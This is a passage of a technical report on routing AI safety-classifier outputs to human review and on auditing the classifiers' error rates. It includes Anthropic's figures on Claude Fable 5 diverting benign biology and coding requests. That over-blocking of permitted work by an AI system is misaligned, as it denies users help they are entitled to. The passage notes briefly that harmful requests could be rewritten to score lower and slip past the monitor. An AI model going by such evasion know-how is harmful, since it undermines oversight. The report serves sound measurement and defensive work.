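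The 400 outputs scored 0.7–0.9 are the most evenly split, with a 50% chance of harm, but reviewing them doesn't reduce the expected loss. Flagging one has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it. Reviewing the outputs scored 0.3–0.5 also breaks even, at a 10% probability of harm, because each miss causes such a large loss.

The result depends heavily on the cost of review.

| Cost of a review | Scores worth reviewing | Outputs reviewed | Total cost, including reviews |
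|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 0 | 1,780 |
| 0.5 | 0.5–0.7 | 500 | 1,650 |
| 0.4 | 0.3–0.9 | 1,700 | 1,480 |
| 0.3 | 0.3–1 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 0.05 | 0.1–1 | 5,000 | 500 |

At a cost of 0.5, review removes 380 false alarms but catches no misses, because the software was already blocking everything in that row. Review can catch the 80 misses scored 0.3–0.5 only if it costs less than 0.5, and catching the 50 scored below 0.1 would be worthwhile only at a cost below about 0.003. An operator who wants review to reduce misses therefore needs a low review cost or a better way to find them.

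The rule also assumes that review is immediate. A person may take minutes to read an output, while a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. The review therefore comes too late to prevent any harm if the software passes the output in the meantime, or to spare the user a false alarm if the software blocks it. R should include the effects of this delay as well as the reviewer's pay.

### Reading a risk–coverage curve

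A risk–coverage curve shows how well a signal picks outputs for review at every level of review. Coverage is the share of outputs that the software decides by itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those outputs. To draw the curve, the operator ranks labelled outputs by the signal, sends the most doubtful to review first and plots selective risk against coverage. Hu's results for reviewing the least confident half of the items are points at 50% coverage on such curves.

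At 100% coverage, every curve equals the classifier's overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 study of selective prediction, uses random ranking as the baseline, which gives a flat line at that rate. A useful signal's curve falls below this line as coverage decreases.

The table gives three curves for the running example. The last column ranks outputs by the error rate of their row, which the operator would have to estimate from labels. The order within each row or margin group is random.

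| Outputs reviewed | Coverage | Random order | Smallest margin first | Highest error rate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.06% | 1.06% | 1.06% |
| 1,300 | 98.7% | 1.06% | 0.61% | 0.33% |
| 4,200 | 95.8% | 1.06% | 0.37% | 0.07% |

Ranking by margin does worse because it leaves the outputs scored above 0.9 until last, although 37.5% of them are false alarms. Ranking by error rate lowers selective risk to 0.2% with about 1,650 reviews, while under ranking by margin it levels off at 0.37%.

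*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) made a similar comparison with toxic comments and a simulated moderator. Reviewing the comments with the most uncertain predictions worked better than reviewing the most toxic ones, across a range of models and review capacities. In the running example, reviewing the 800 highest-scoring outputs would correct 300 errors, while reviewing the 800 with the highest error rates would correct 530.

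The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. In the example, the AURC is 1.06% for random order, about 0.37% for the margin and about 0.06% for the error rate.

About four-fifths of the 0.06% area comes from coverage below 95%, which no operator would use because it would require more than 5,000 reviews. An operator with a fixed review budget should compare curves at the coverage that budget allows.

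AURC also gives great weight to high-confidence errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains that selective risk divides the errors among automatically decided outputs by the number of those outputs, which is tiny at low coverage. With 100,000 outputs, an error on the most confident decision adds about 17 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

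Their alternative divides the remaining errors by all outputs, which reduces that factor to two. If reviewers are always right, the result at each level of coverage is the combined error rate of the classifier and reviewers. Switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

### Why the better signal changes with the aim

An ordinary risk–coverage curve counts every error equally, but the operator can plot expected loss instead. Yadav did this with the losses used above: 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. Yadav used the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that the comment was harmful.

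| Signal used to choose comments for review | Area under the cost curve |
|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 0.417 |
| Closeness of the score to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Spread over six sub-questions | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.546 |

The score's closeness to 0.5 is better than the spread for reducing cost, even though it was useless for finding contested comments and the spread was good at that. Closeness to 0.5 achieves about a third of the possible improvement over random order, while the spread is barely better than chance.

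The main reason is that contested comments do not have the highest expected loss when decided automatically. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review. The expected loss is highest when it is the same for passing and removing, which happens when one rater in six (about 17%) calls the comment toxic.

Escalating comments with scores near 0.5 helped, even though 0.5 is far from 17%, because the model's scores were much too high. Recalibration converted a score of 0.5 to a probability of 24%, so choosing scores near 0.5 happened to select many comments with probabilities near 17%.

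Yadav confirmed this with the recalibrated probabilities. Escalating the comments closest to 17% gave an area of 0.504, the same as the original score, and ranking by expected cost gave 0.505. Escalating those closest to 50% gave 0.554, slightly worse than random. An operator who recalibrates a classifier but still escalates the outputs closest to 50% could therefore make review less useful. Ranking by expected cost avoids this problem.

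The original score also did better than the spread in 12 of 15 combinations of penalties, and did worse only when a miss was just twice as bad as a false alarm. This is weaker support than it seems, because five of the combinations set the penalty for a review at 1.0. If the penalty for a false alarm is also 1, no comment is worth reviewing in those five.

The study also treats a split among raters as a probability of error. If 30% of raters call a comment toxic, allowing it counts as a 30% chance of missing a toxic comment. Contested content may have no correct answer, so the penalty for a decision measures how many raters would object to it and how much weight the operator gives their objections.

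### Training a second model to predict errors

An operator with labelled outputs can train a small model to predict when the classifier will be wrong. Bachar and colleagues did this for nine language models used as content moderators. The error predictor combined three kinds of signal:

- the probabilities of the possible answers, including their entropy and the gap between the two most likely
- the confidence that the moderating model stated
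- whether the moderating model answered "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition"

The predictor was a ridge regression, which gives each signal a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. The researchers converted its output into a probability that the moderating model was right, and escalated cases where that probability fell below a threshold.

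They tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 English texts and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares how well it and the best single signal based on answer probabilities tell wrong verdicts from right ones, measured by AUROC.

| Moderating model | Texts, single signal | Texts, combined | Videos, single signal | Videos, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
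| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On texts, the combined predictor did better for all seven models tested, though the gain was tiny for some. On videos, it did better for only three of nine models. This may be partly because the predictor had only about 800 training examples for videos, compared with about 3,500 for texts.

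Removing any of the three kinds of signal generally raised costs. For texts, the answer probabilities usually mattered most. The two "inconclusive" labels helped most with two Gemini models, although they appeared in fewer than 5% of cases.

The reported savings are less convincing. For GPT-4o-mini on texts, the paper gives a cost of $38 with the combined predictor, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict without review. But its formula subtracts the loss avoided by each caught error from a total that already excludes that loss, so the comparison counts each avoided loss twice.

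The saving can be recalculated from the published scores. The test set had 150 errors, and the predictor appears to have caught about 105 of them by escalating 148 cases. The paper assumes that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. The 45 remaining errors and 148 reviews therefore cost as much as about 140 errors, compared with 150 for no review, so the saving is 7% rather than 70%.

By the same calculation, review gives a saving over no review for only two of the seven models on texts and none of the nine on videos. At this price, a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and few of the escalated verdicts were that likely to be wrong.

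The combined predictor still has a clear advantage over the single signals for GPT-4o-mini. Sending outputs to review based on the gap between the two most likely answers caught about 117 errors but required 331 reviews, for a loss equivalent to about 245 errors. If an error were ten times as bad as a review, both methods would be far better than no review, but the difference between them would be small. The loss would be equivalent to about 60 errors for the combined predictor and 66 for the gap.

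Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a content-moderation company, which gave them access to realistic costs. They based the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave. That may suit a company that moderates for paying clients, but it leaves out harm to anyone else. They also assigned the same cost to misses and false alarms, so an operator of a safety classifier would need to replace both figures.

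An error predictor that ranks errors better can still lead to higher penalties. Yu and colleagues tested one on 1,208 days of river data, where a classifier predicted whether the water would be too warm for salmon. They set the penalty at 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The trained predictor ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but its decisions led to an average penalty of 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for the confidence. Because the penalty for a miss was so high, the predictor had to detect error probabilities of around 1%, which is difficult with 1,195 training examples.

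Adjusting the threshold to suit the costs, without any review, reduced the cost to 0.596. The trained predictor reduced it only slightly further, although it sent 44% of days to a reviewer. An operator should therefore choose a sensible threshold first and then measure how much review adds.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The rule so far assumes that reviewers are always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption and leaves reviewer error to later work. Yu and colleagues include it by adding the expected cost of a reviewer's mistakes. If a is the reviewer's accuracy, the full cost of escalating an output is:

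R + (1 − a) × (M × q + F × (1 − q))

For the outputs scored 0.5–0.7 in the running example, q is 24%. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the reviewer's errors raise the cost of escalation from 0.50 to about 0.60, which is still less than the 0.76 for an automatic decision. The two costs are equal when the reviewer is right about 87% of the time, and below that the operator should leave the decision to the software.

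Review can make decisions more accurate and still not be worthwhile. The classifier is right on only 24% of the outputs in that row, so a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would correct many errors. But the remaining mistakes and the reviewer's time would together outweigh the errors prevented.

The formula uses the same reviewer accuracy for every output, but reviewers are probably less accurate on difficult outputs, which are the ones the operator escalates. A random sample would then overestimate their accuracy on escalated outputs, so the operator should measure it on those outputs directly, for example by having a senior reviewer recheck some of them.

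The mix of outputs in the queue can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth images when half of their images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were. In general, people did worse on whichever kind made up most of their queue.

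The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Studies of airport screening and similar searches have found the opposite problem, that people overlook rare targets. These conflicting results make it hard to predict which error a moderator would make, especially since the galaxy study gave participants no feedback and professional reviewers would have time to learn the usual mix.

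Escalation methods can easily produce such lopsided queues. In the same paper, the researchers removed training examples of one class from a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. That class then made up 90% to 93% of the escalated tweets, up from about half. In the running example, 76% of the outputs worth reviewing are benign. The researchers suggest telling reviewers about the mix, which takes little effort, but they did not test whether it helps.

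A single review of contested content only replaces the software's decision with one person's, so settling such cases fairly requires several reviewers or an agreed procedure.

### Limited review capacity

If reviewers cannot handle every output that the rule selects, they should take those with the largest expected saving, which is the expected cost of the automatic decision minus the full cost of review. Suppose a review costs 0.3 in the running example, so that 2,500 outputs are worth reviewing, but reviewers have time for only 500. Outputs scored 0.5–0.7 again offer the largest savings, at 0.46 each. Yu and colleagues prove that each additional review then saves no more than the one before it, so the first few reviewers are the most valuable.

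Ranking outputs by probability of error would make less effective use of reviewers at some review capacities. The classifier is wrong on 37.5% of the 800 outputs scored above 0.9, and on only 10% of the 800 scored 0.3–0.5. But errors in the second group are misses, which are weighted more heavily, so the average loss from an automatic decision is 0.50 there, compared with 0.375 in the first group.

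*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to do something about the error. In its benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking by risk reduced exposure to wrong answers by almost the same amount as ranking by the value of review. Ranking by value did better on a measure that accounts for what a reviewer can fix, but the benchmark used assumed values for how fixable each type of error was.

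Available capacity also changes over time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) notes that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms often send posts to review if their estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. When many doubtful posts arrive at once, the queue grows and harmful posts stay online while they wait. When few arrive, reviewers have time to check posts outside that range.

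Fixed thresholds also ignore differences between types of post with the same average harmfulness. Suppose posts of one type are all mildly harmful, while another type mixes very harmful posts with harmless ones. Review adds little for the first type because the software can treat every post the same way, but only a person can separate the harmful posts from the harmless ones in the second.

In Lykouris and Weng's solution, the software estimates the loss from deciding a post automatically, over the whole time that users would see it, and sends the post to review only if this loss exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the extra loss from this rule grows roughly with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. For systems that use only software or only people, the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.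 *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using a method that learns how accurate a model is at each level of stated confidence while reviewers work through a queue.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and that posts can stay online while they await a decision. A chatbot's output usually can't wait for review, so the harm from delay would grow much faster for live answers, and the software would send fewer of them to reviewers.

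Reviewers' decisions also supply labels for improving the classifier, but only for the outputs it escalates, so it may never get the labels needed to correct a confident mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve some review time for types of post whose harmfulness is still poorly known, even when the expected benefit of reviewing the individual post would not justify it. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so that collecting labels does not displace the reviews that prevent serious errors.

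## Estimating error rates on live traffic

To learn how often a classifier is wrong on live traffic, an operator needs an audit in which people label a random sample of that traffic, including outputs that passed with very low scores. Many operators instead have figures that take no extra work to collect, such as the share of outputs blocked, and these are easy to mistake for error rates.

### Blocks, appeals and benchmarks

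The share of outputs blocked includes both correct blocks and false alarms, but not misses. In the running example it is 1.7%, made up of 820 harmful outputs and 880 benign ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would lower the share to 1.2%, but that figure would not include the extra misses. The share could also fall because users made fewer harmful requests.

The share of appeals upheld, meaning decided in the user's favour, depends heavily on who appeals. In both of the following cases, 52% of the classifier's blocks are wrong and reviewers are assumed to be always right. If 10% of users appeal when the classifier blocks a benign output and 5% appeal when it blocks a harmful one, 88 of about 129 appeals succeed, or 68%. If those rates are 2% and 10% instead, 18% succeed. Appeals also contain almost no information about harmful outputs the classifier missed, since a user who got a harmful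 answer has no reason to complain.

Benchmark error rates are measured on texts that researchers chose, usually because they are difficult or risky. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows how much such texts can differ from ordinary use. Claude Fable 5's classifiers divert some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, apparently because of these safeguards. If so, the safeguards affected more than a third of the questions. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. Anthropic's figure for ordinary sessions at launch was under 5%.

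### Designing an audit

An audit starts with the classifier's score for every output in a fixed period of traffic. The operator groups the outputs by score, draws a random sample from each group and has people label it. The operator can sample much more heavily from groups where errors are common, then correct for this using the number of outputs in each group. The estimate is still unbiased, and the same number of labels gives a narrower confidence interval. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, recommend this design when one class is much rarer than the other.

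If group h has N_h outputs, and raters find k_h errors among n_h labels, then:

estimated errors = Σ N_h × k_h / n_h

standard error = √(Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h)

p_h is the share of outputs in the group that are errors. The standard error is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). This rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns the most labels to large groups and groups with error rates near 50%. The operator doesn't know p_h in advance, but can estimate it well enough from a small pilot or the previous audit.

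Raters should not see the score or the software's decision, because either could sway them in a close case. Mixing passed and flagged outputs in one queue helps hide the decision. Raters also need the policy and enough of the conversation to apply it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* points out that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a rater who sees only the user's last message may not find what triggered the classifier. The software blocks some requests before the model writes anything, and the rater then has to label the request.

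Estimating error rates on live traffic requires the operator to keep the traffic long enough to sample it. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic. One stated purpose is to identify false positives, and Anthropic logs every time a person accesses the data.

### Two thousand labels in the running example

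Suppose the operator can label 2,000 outputs. A uniform random sample of that size would contain about 20 harmful outputs, 18 false alarms and 4 misses. The estimated number of false alarms would have a standard error of 100,000 × √(0.0088 × 0.9912 / 2,000), or about 209, when the true number is 880. For misses, the standard error would be 95, when the true number is 180.

The operator could instead put 1,000 labels in the lowest score group and 200 in each of the others. The table shows one likely result. The weight is the number of outputs each label represents.

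| Score | Outputs | Labels | Weight | Labelled harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 2,500 | 200 | 12.5 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 800 | 200 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 48 | 120 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9–1 | 800 | 200 | 4 | 125 | 500 |

Adding the first three rows gives an estimate of 225 misses. Multiplying the benign labels in the last three rows by their weights and adding the results gives an estimate of 880 false alarms. Raters labelled 298 of the 2,000 outputs harmful, so without the weights, prevalence would appear to be 14.9% instead of about 1%. The false-alarm rate would appear to be 19% instead of 0.9%, and the miss rate 8% instead of 21.5%.

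| Design | Standard error, false alarms | Standard error, misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 labels, uniform | 209 | 95 |
| 1,000 in the lowest group, 200 in each other group | 34 | 75 |
| 2,000 labels on passed outputs only, Neyman allocation | no estimate | 62 |

Sampling by group cuts the standard error on false alarms by a factor of six, because all the false alarms are among 1,700 flagged outputs and 600 of the labels now go to those outputs. It gives a 95% interval of about 810 to 950 false alarms, or a false-alarm rate between 0.8% and 1.0%. The operator could also label all 1,700 and know the number exactly, apart from mistakes by the raters.

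### Why misses are hard to count

The standard error on misses falls much less, from 95 to 75, and the lowest group accounts for 84% of the remaining variance. One in 1,900 outputs in that group is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 has a 59% chance of containing none. The true number of misses for the whole classifier is 180, but the estimate is about 130 if the sample contains no harmful outputs, 225 if it contains one, and 320 if it contains two.

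The standard error formula is also unreliable here, so the operator should use a Wilson interval for the lowest group. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the interval runs from 0 to about 360 misses. With one harmful output, as in the table, it runs from 17 to about 540. Combining this with the uncertainty in the next two groups gives a total of 130 to 670 misses, or a miss rate of about 13% to 45%. Publishing only the 21.5% estimate would hide this uncertainty.

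Rater mistakes can be a bigger problem than chance. If raters wrongly call 0.5% of benign outputs harmful, they will mislabel about five of the 1,000 in the lowest group. Each has a weight of 95, so these mistakes add roughly 475 nonexistent misses to the estimate, more than twice the true total. Every "harmful" label in that group therefore needs a second and perhaps a third opinion, which adds little work because there are so few of these labels.

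Reducing the standard error to 18, a tenth of the true number of misses, would take about 16,000 labels, even if they covered every passed output scoring above 0.1. Repeating the 2,000-label audit every month for a year would reduce the standard error of the monthly average to about 22, but the average would obscure any change during the year.

The operator can also reduce the standard error without more labels by dividing the lowest group with a second signal. Suppose another judge reads all 95,000 outputs in that group and flags 950 of them, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. If the operator splits the 1,000 labels evenly between the outputs the judge flagged and the rest, the standard error on all misses falls from 75 to 53. A poor judge would waste labels, but it would not bias the estimate, because people still label a random sample of the outputs it passed.

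Running a second model over all traffic is becoming affordable. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. It includes the kind of harm and a priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

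The 78% measures agreement with another classifier. It would equal the share of harmful conversations caught only if the stronger classifier flagged every harmful conversation and no others. It leaves out harmful conversations that both methods pass, and some probably exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the stronger classifier flagged 1% of conversations, it would flag fewer than half of those that self-assessment flags, even with self-assessment's false-positive rate at 1%. This level of agreement is good enough for dividing traffic into groups, but the error rate still has to come from human labels.

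### Estimating prevalence between audits

An operator who audits in January may want to know in March whether harm has become more common, without paying for new labels. Wu and Resnick divide this task into two steps. The operator first uses labels from a base period to learn how scores relate to harm, then estimates how common harm is in a later period using only that period's scores. The second step requires an assumption about what has stayed the same between the two periods.

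One option is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, meaning that outputs with a given score are harmful as often as before. The alternative is to assume that harmful and benign outputs each have the same score distribution as before, though their proportions may have changed. The prevalence correction to scores relies on the second assumption.

The choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose the share of flagged outputs in the running example rises from 1.7% to 2.5%. In the base period, 48.2% of flagged outputs and 0.18% of passed outputs were harmful. With a stable calibration curve, the new prevalence is:

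0.025 × 48.2% + 0.975 × 0.18% ≈ 1.4%

With stable scores in each class, the classifier still flags 82% of harmful outputs and 0.89% of benign ones. The prevalence π then has to satisfy:

0.82π + 0.0089(1 − π) = 0.025

This gives about 2.0%. The same rise in flags implies a 40% increase in harm under one method and a doubling under the other.

Assuming a stable calibration curve dampens changes in the estimated prevalence, while assuming stable class scores amplifies them. With the calibration curve, the estimate here always lies between 0.18% and 48.2%. If the flagged share fell to 0.8%, it would be lower than expected from false alarms alone, so the method based on stable class scores would give a prevalence of zero. The calibration curve would give about 0.6%.

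Wu and Resnick connect the assumptions to how labels arise. If people first intend something harmful and then write accordingly, the class determines the text, and the distribution of scores within each class is more likely to be stable. If readers decide from the text whether it is harmful, a stable calibration curve is more plausible. The curve can still move if two kinds of text have the same score but different rates of harm, and one of them becomes more common.

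Their simulations show what happens when the assumption is wrong. Each used 20,000 items in the base period and 20,000 in the later one, with up to 200 labels from each of ten score ranges.

| What was stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable class scores | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class scores | weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
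| Calibration | strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration | weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even a weak classifier gives a good estimate when the assumption is right, but a wrong assumption puts a strong classifier's estimate off by a few points and makes a weak one's useless. The prevalences in these tests were far higher than they would be in a safety classifier's traffic, and when harm is rare, small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate distort the estimate much more.

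Wu and Resnick also estimated how many Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and about 1,150 labelled comments per platform from August 2021. The sampling error was small, but the two assumptions led to quite different estimates. Towards the end of the year, the estimates for Twitter/X were higher than those for Reddit under one assumption and lower under the other.

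In May 2022 Perspective API began to give many comments lower scores, which let Wu and Resnick compare the two assumptions. They fitted a separate calibration curve for the new version. The estimates that assumed stable calibration barely changed, while those that assumed stable class scores dropped sharply. Toxicity itself is unlikely to have fallen on all three platforms in the same week, so stable calibration was probably the better assumption. Wu and Resnick suggest that operators run this check deliberately, using two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. Labelling a second sample from the later period is a more direct test.

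Neither method can replace an audit of error rates. One method assumes stable class scores, which fixes the miss rate at 18% and the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, so it cannot detect a change in either. The other assumes a stable calibration curve, so the rise in flags to 2.5% would imply that the miss rate had fallen to 13%, even though nobody had checked any new outputs. If users have learned to write harmful requests that score lower, both assumptions fail, and estimated prevalence may fall while true prevalence rises.

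### Very rare violations

Facebook faced the problem of rare misses on a much larger scale. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a method the company was using by 2020 to estimate how much prohibited content remained after its classifiers had removed the clearest cases. For some policies, as few as one item in 100,000 broke the rules. Facebook could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days none of the labeled items were violations.

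The usual way to get an interval was bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the labelled items and recalculates the estimate each time. If the labelled items include no violations, neither does any new sample, and the interval shrinks to zero. Torabi and colleagues instead divided the scores into five to ten ranges and started each range with equal small fractions of an imaginary violation and an imaginary permitted item. They updated these counts with the real labels, weighted each range by its share of all content and reported the upper end of a 95% interval. The calculation was simple enough to run as a database query.

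A second version gave more detailed estimates by using 100 score ranges and sharing information between neighbouring ones. It also allowed the frequency of harm to fall at the highest scores, a pattern that was common at Facebook because the company had already removed most of the high-scoring violating items.

In simulations based on real scores, a policy with three violations per 10,000 items needed at least 20,000 labels for a reliable upper limit on the violation rate. With 30,000 labels, the average interval was still four per 10,000 wide, which is more than the rate itself. For another policy, with 26 violations per 10,000, the new methods needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. In the running example, 18 of every 10,000 passed outputs are harmful, a rate between those of the two policies, but the audit has only 2,000 labels.

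Facebook pooled labels over up to 30 days, or roughly 30,000 labels per policy. According to its experts, a longer period would have hidden important changes. A smaller operator faces the same tradeoff between precise estimates and quick detection of changes, but with fewer labels.

The imaginary items matter most when labels are scarce. In the running example, the lowest group had no harmful outputs among 1,000 labels. The simpler method would put that group's upper limit at about 90 harmful outputs, while the Wilson interval puts it at about 360. If the group really held 150, there would be a 21% chance of finding none in the sample and reporting a limit that was much too low. The simpler method is better suited to tens of thousands of labels than to a thousand.

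More recent work narrows the intervals for estimates made without new labels. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) estimates the score distributions of both classes and the new prevalence together, so that the interval includes the uncertainty from both the labelled and the unlabelled data. The method sorts scores into eight ranges with equal numbers of labelled examples. Shifting every score upwards did not affect the results with these ranges, whereas ranges of equal width gave wider intervals that contained the true prevalence less often. Using 16 or 32 ranges brought little benefit and sometimes made the intervals too narrow.

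Their 90% intervals were narrower than those of the other methods they tested when the classifier was strong (an AUROC of at least 0.86) and the labelled set was more than half the size of the unlabelled set. An operator with 2,000 labels and millions of outputs has far less labelled data than that. The tests also used labelled sets in which roughly half or more of the examples were positive, and averaged the results over prevalences from 0% to 100%, so they provide little evidence about performance at 1%. The interval also assumes stable class scores and does not widen when that assumption is wrong.

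### Refusals and diversions in production

Anthropic has published several figures from live traffic, and each measures something different. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) tested classifiers designed to block misuse, such as requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. On 5,000 real conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 conversations. If the classifiers only added refusals and never removed any, the 95% interval would be 0.24 to 0.59 points.

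The increase in refusals is close to a false-alarm rate, because very few ordinary users ask about such weapons, so most of the extra refusals were probably mistakes. It also includes any correct refusals. It doesn't measure misses, which the researchers looked for separately by paying people to attack the system.

The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain two or three refusals, so measuring it requires far more traffic than the first study used. The two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one is an increase over the same model without classifiers, while the later one is the share of traffic refused.

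The figures for Claude Fable 5 are much higher because its classifiers cover far more. In the launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no diversion to the weaker model. Because the post came out on launch day, its data must come largely from before general use. Anthropic suspended the model three days later and restored it on 1 July with an additional classifier that flags benign coding requests more often. Its announcement gives no new share of sessions, so the July rate could have been higher.

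A share of sessions is also different from a share of requests. If 5% of sessions contained one diversion each and a session averaged 20 requests, the classifiers would have diverted 0.25% of requests. After a diversion, the company's apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so later requests don't reach Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic's billing guide explains that its API reports both classifier blocks and the model's own decisions to decline as refusals, and that only a separate field identifies the classifier. Developers who calculate their own rate from a raw count of refusals will therefore mix the two.

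The number of diversions that were errors is harder to estimate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one. The question is harmless, but Anthropic had decided to divert most biology and chemistry requests at launch, so the classifier may have applied its policy correctly. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the policy's scope, and a false negative as a failure to fire on content within it. Under that definition, a company can lower its false-positive rate by widening the policy. An audit should therefore state whether raters judged outputs by the policy's scope or by actual harm, and ideally report error rates under both standards.

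The figures for later changes also count interventions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology diversions in its own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated that figure in September and added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology change must have removed many false alarms, but its effect on the overall share of sessions diverted depends on how many diversions concerned biology before the change. If half did, a rate of 5% would fall to about 2.9%.

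The company's help page says that, as of September 2026, false-positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier language model development. It does not give the rates, but the ranking implies that cybersecurity had the highest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, still says the safeguards route many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

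### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

European law requires some companies to publish an error rate. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes online intermediaries, apart from the smallest, report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they moderate automatically, they have to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the systems they use. The article does not define the rate, and the definition matters more than any likely difference between two classifiers. In the running example, assuming again that 10% of wrongly blocked users appeal and reviewers are always right, the possibilities include:

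| Error rate defined as | Result |
|---|---|
| False alarms as a share of benign outputs | 0.9% |
| All errors as a share of all outputs | 1.1% |
| Successful appeals as a share of blocked outputs | 5% |
| Misses as a share of harmful outputs | 18% |
| False alarms as a share of blocked outputs | 52% |

A rate based on appeals is the easiest to produce, because Article 15 separately requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. But the rate falls when fewer people appeal, for instance because the form is hard to find. Under the second definition, even a system that blocked nothing would have an error rate of only 1%.

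Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down their accuracy figures by official language. The breakdown matters for audits because errors in a small language barely affect the overall rate. A uniform sample of 2,000 outputs would include only about 20 in a language with 1% of the traffic, too few to estimate any of the rates in the table. Labeling 2,000 outputs in each of the 24 official languages would take 48,000 labels, and the miss rate in each language would still be as uncertain as in the running example.

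## Which measurements predict error rates in use

An audit measures errors in past traffic, and counting misses takes thousands of labels. Measurements such as the share of outputs near the threshold take less work, and an operator can compute them every day, but they are worth acting on only if they predict what the next audit would find. A brief literature search found no study that compares such measurements with audited errors from a safety classifier in production. The evidence comes from labelled datasets, many of them unrelated to safety, and from simulated changes in traffic.

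### What a useful prediction would do

A measurement could help an operator choose between classifiers, find the harm categories with the most errors, or notice the weeks when errors increase. For each use, it should rank the classifiers, categories or weeks in the same order as a later audit does. A measurement that works for one use may not work for the others.

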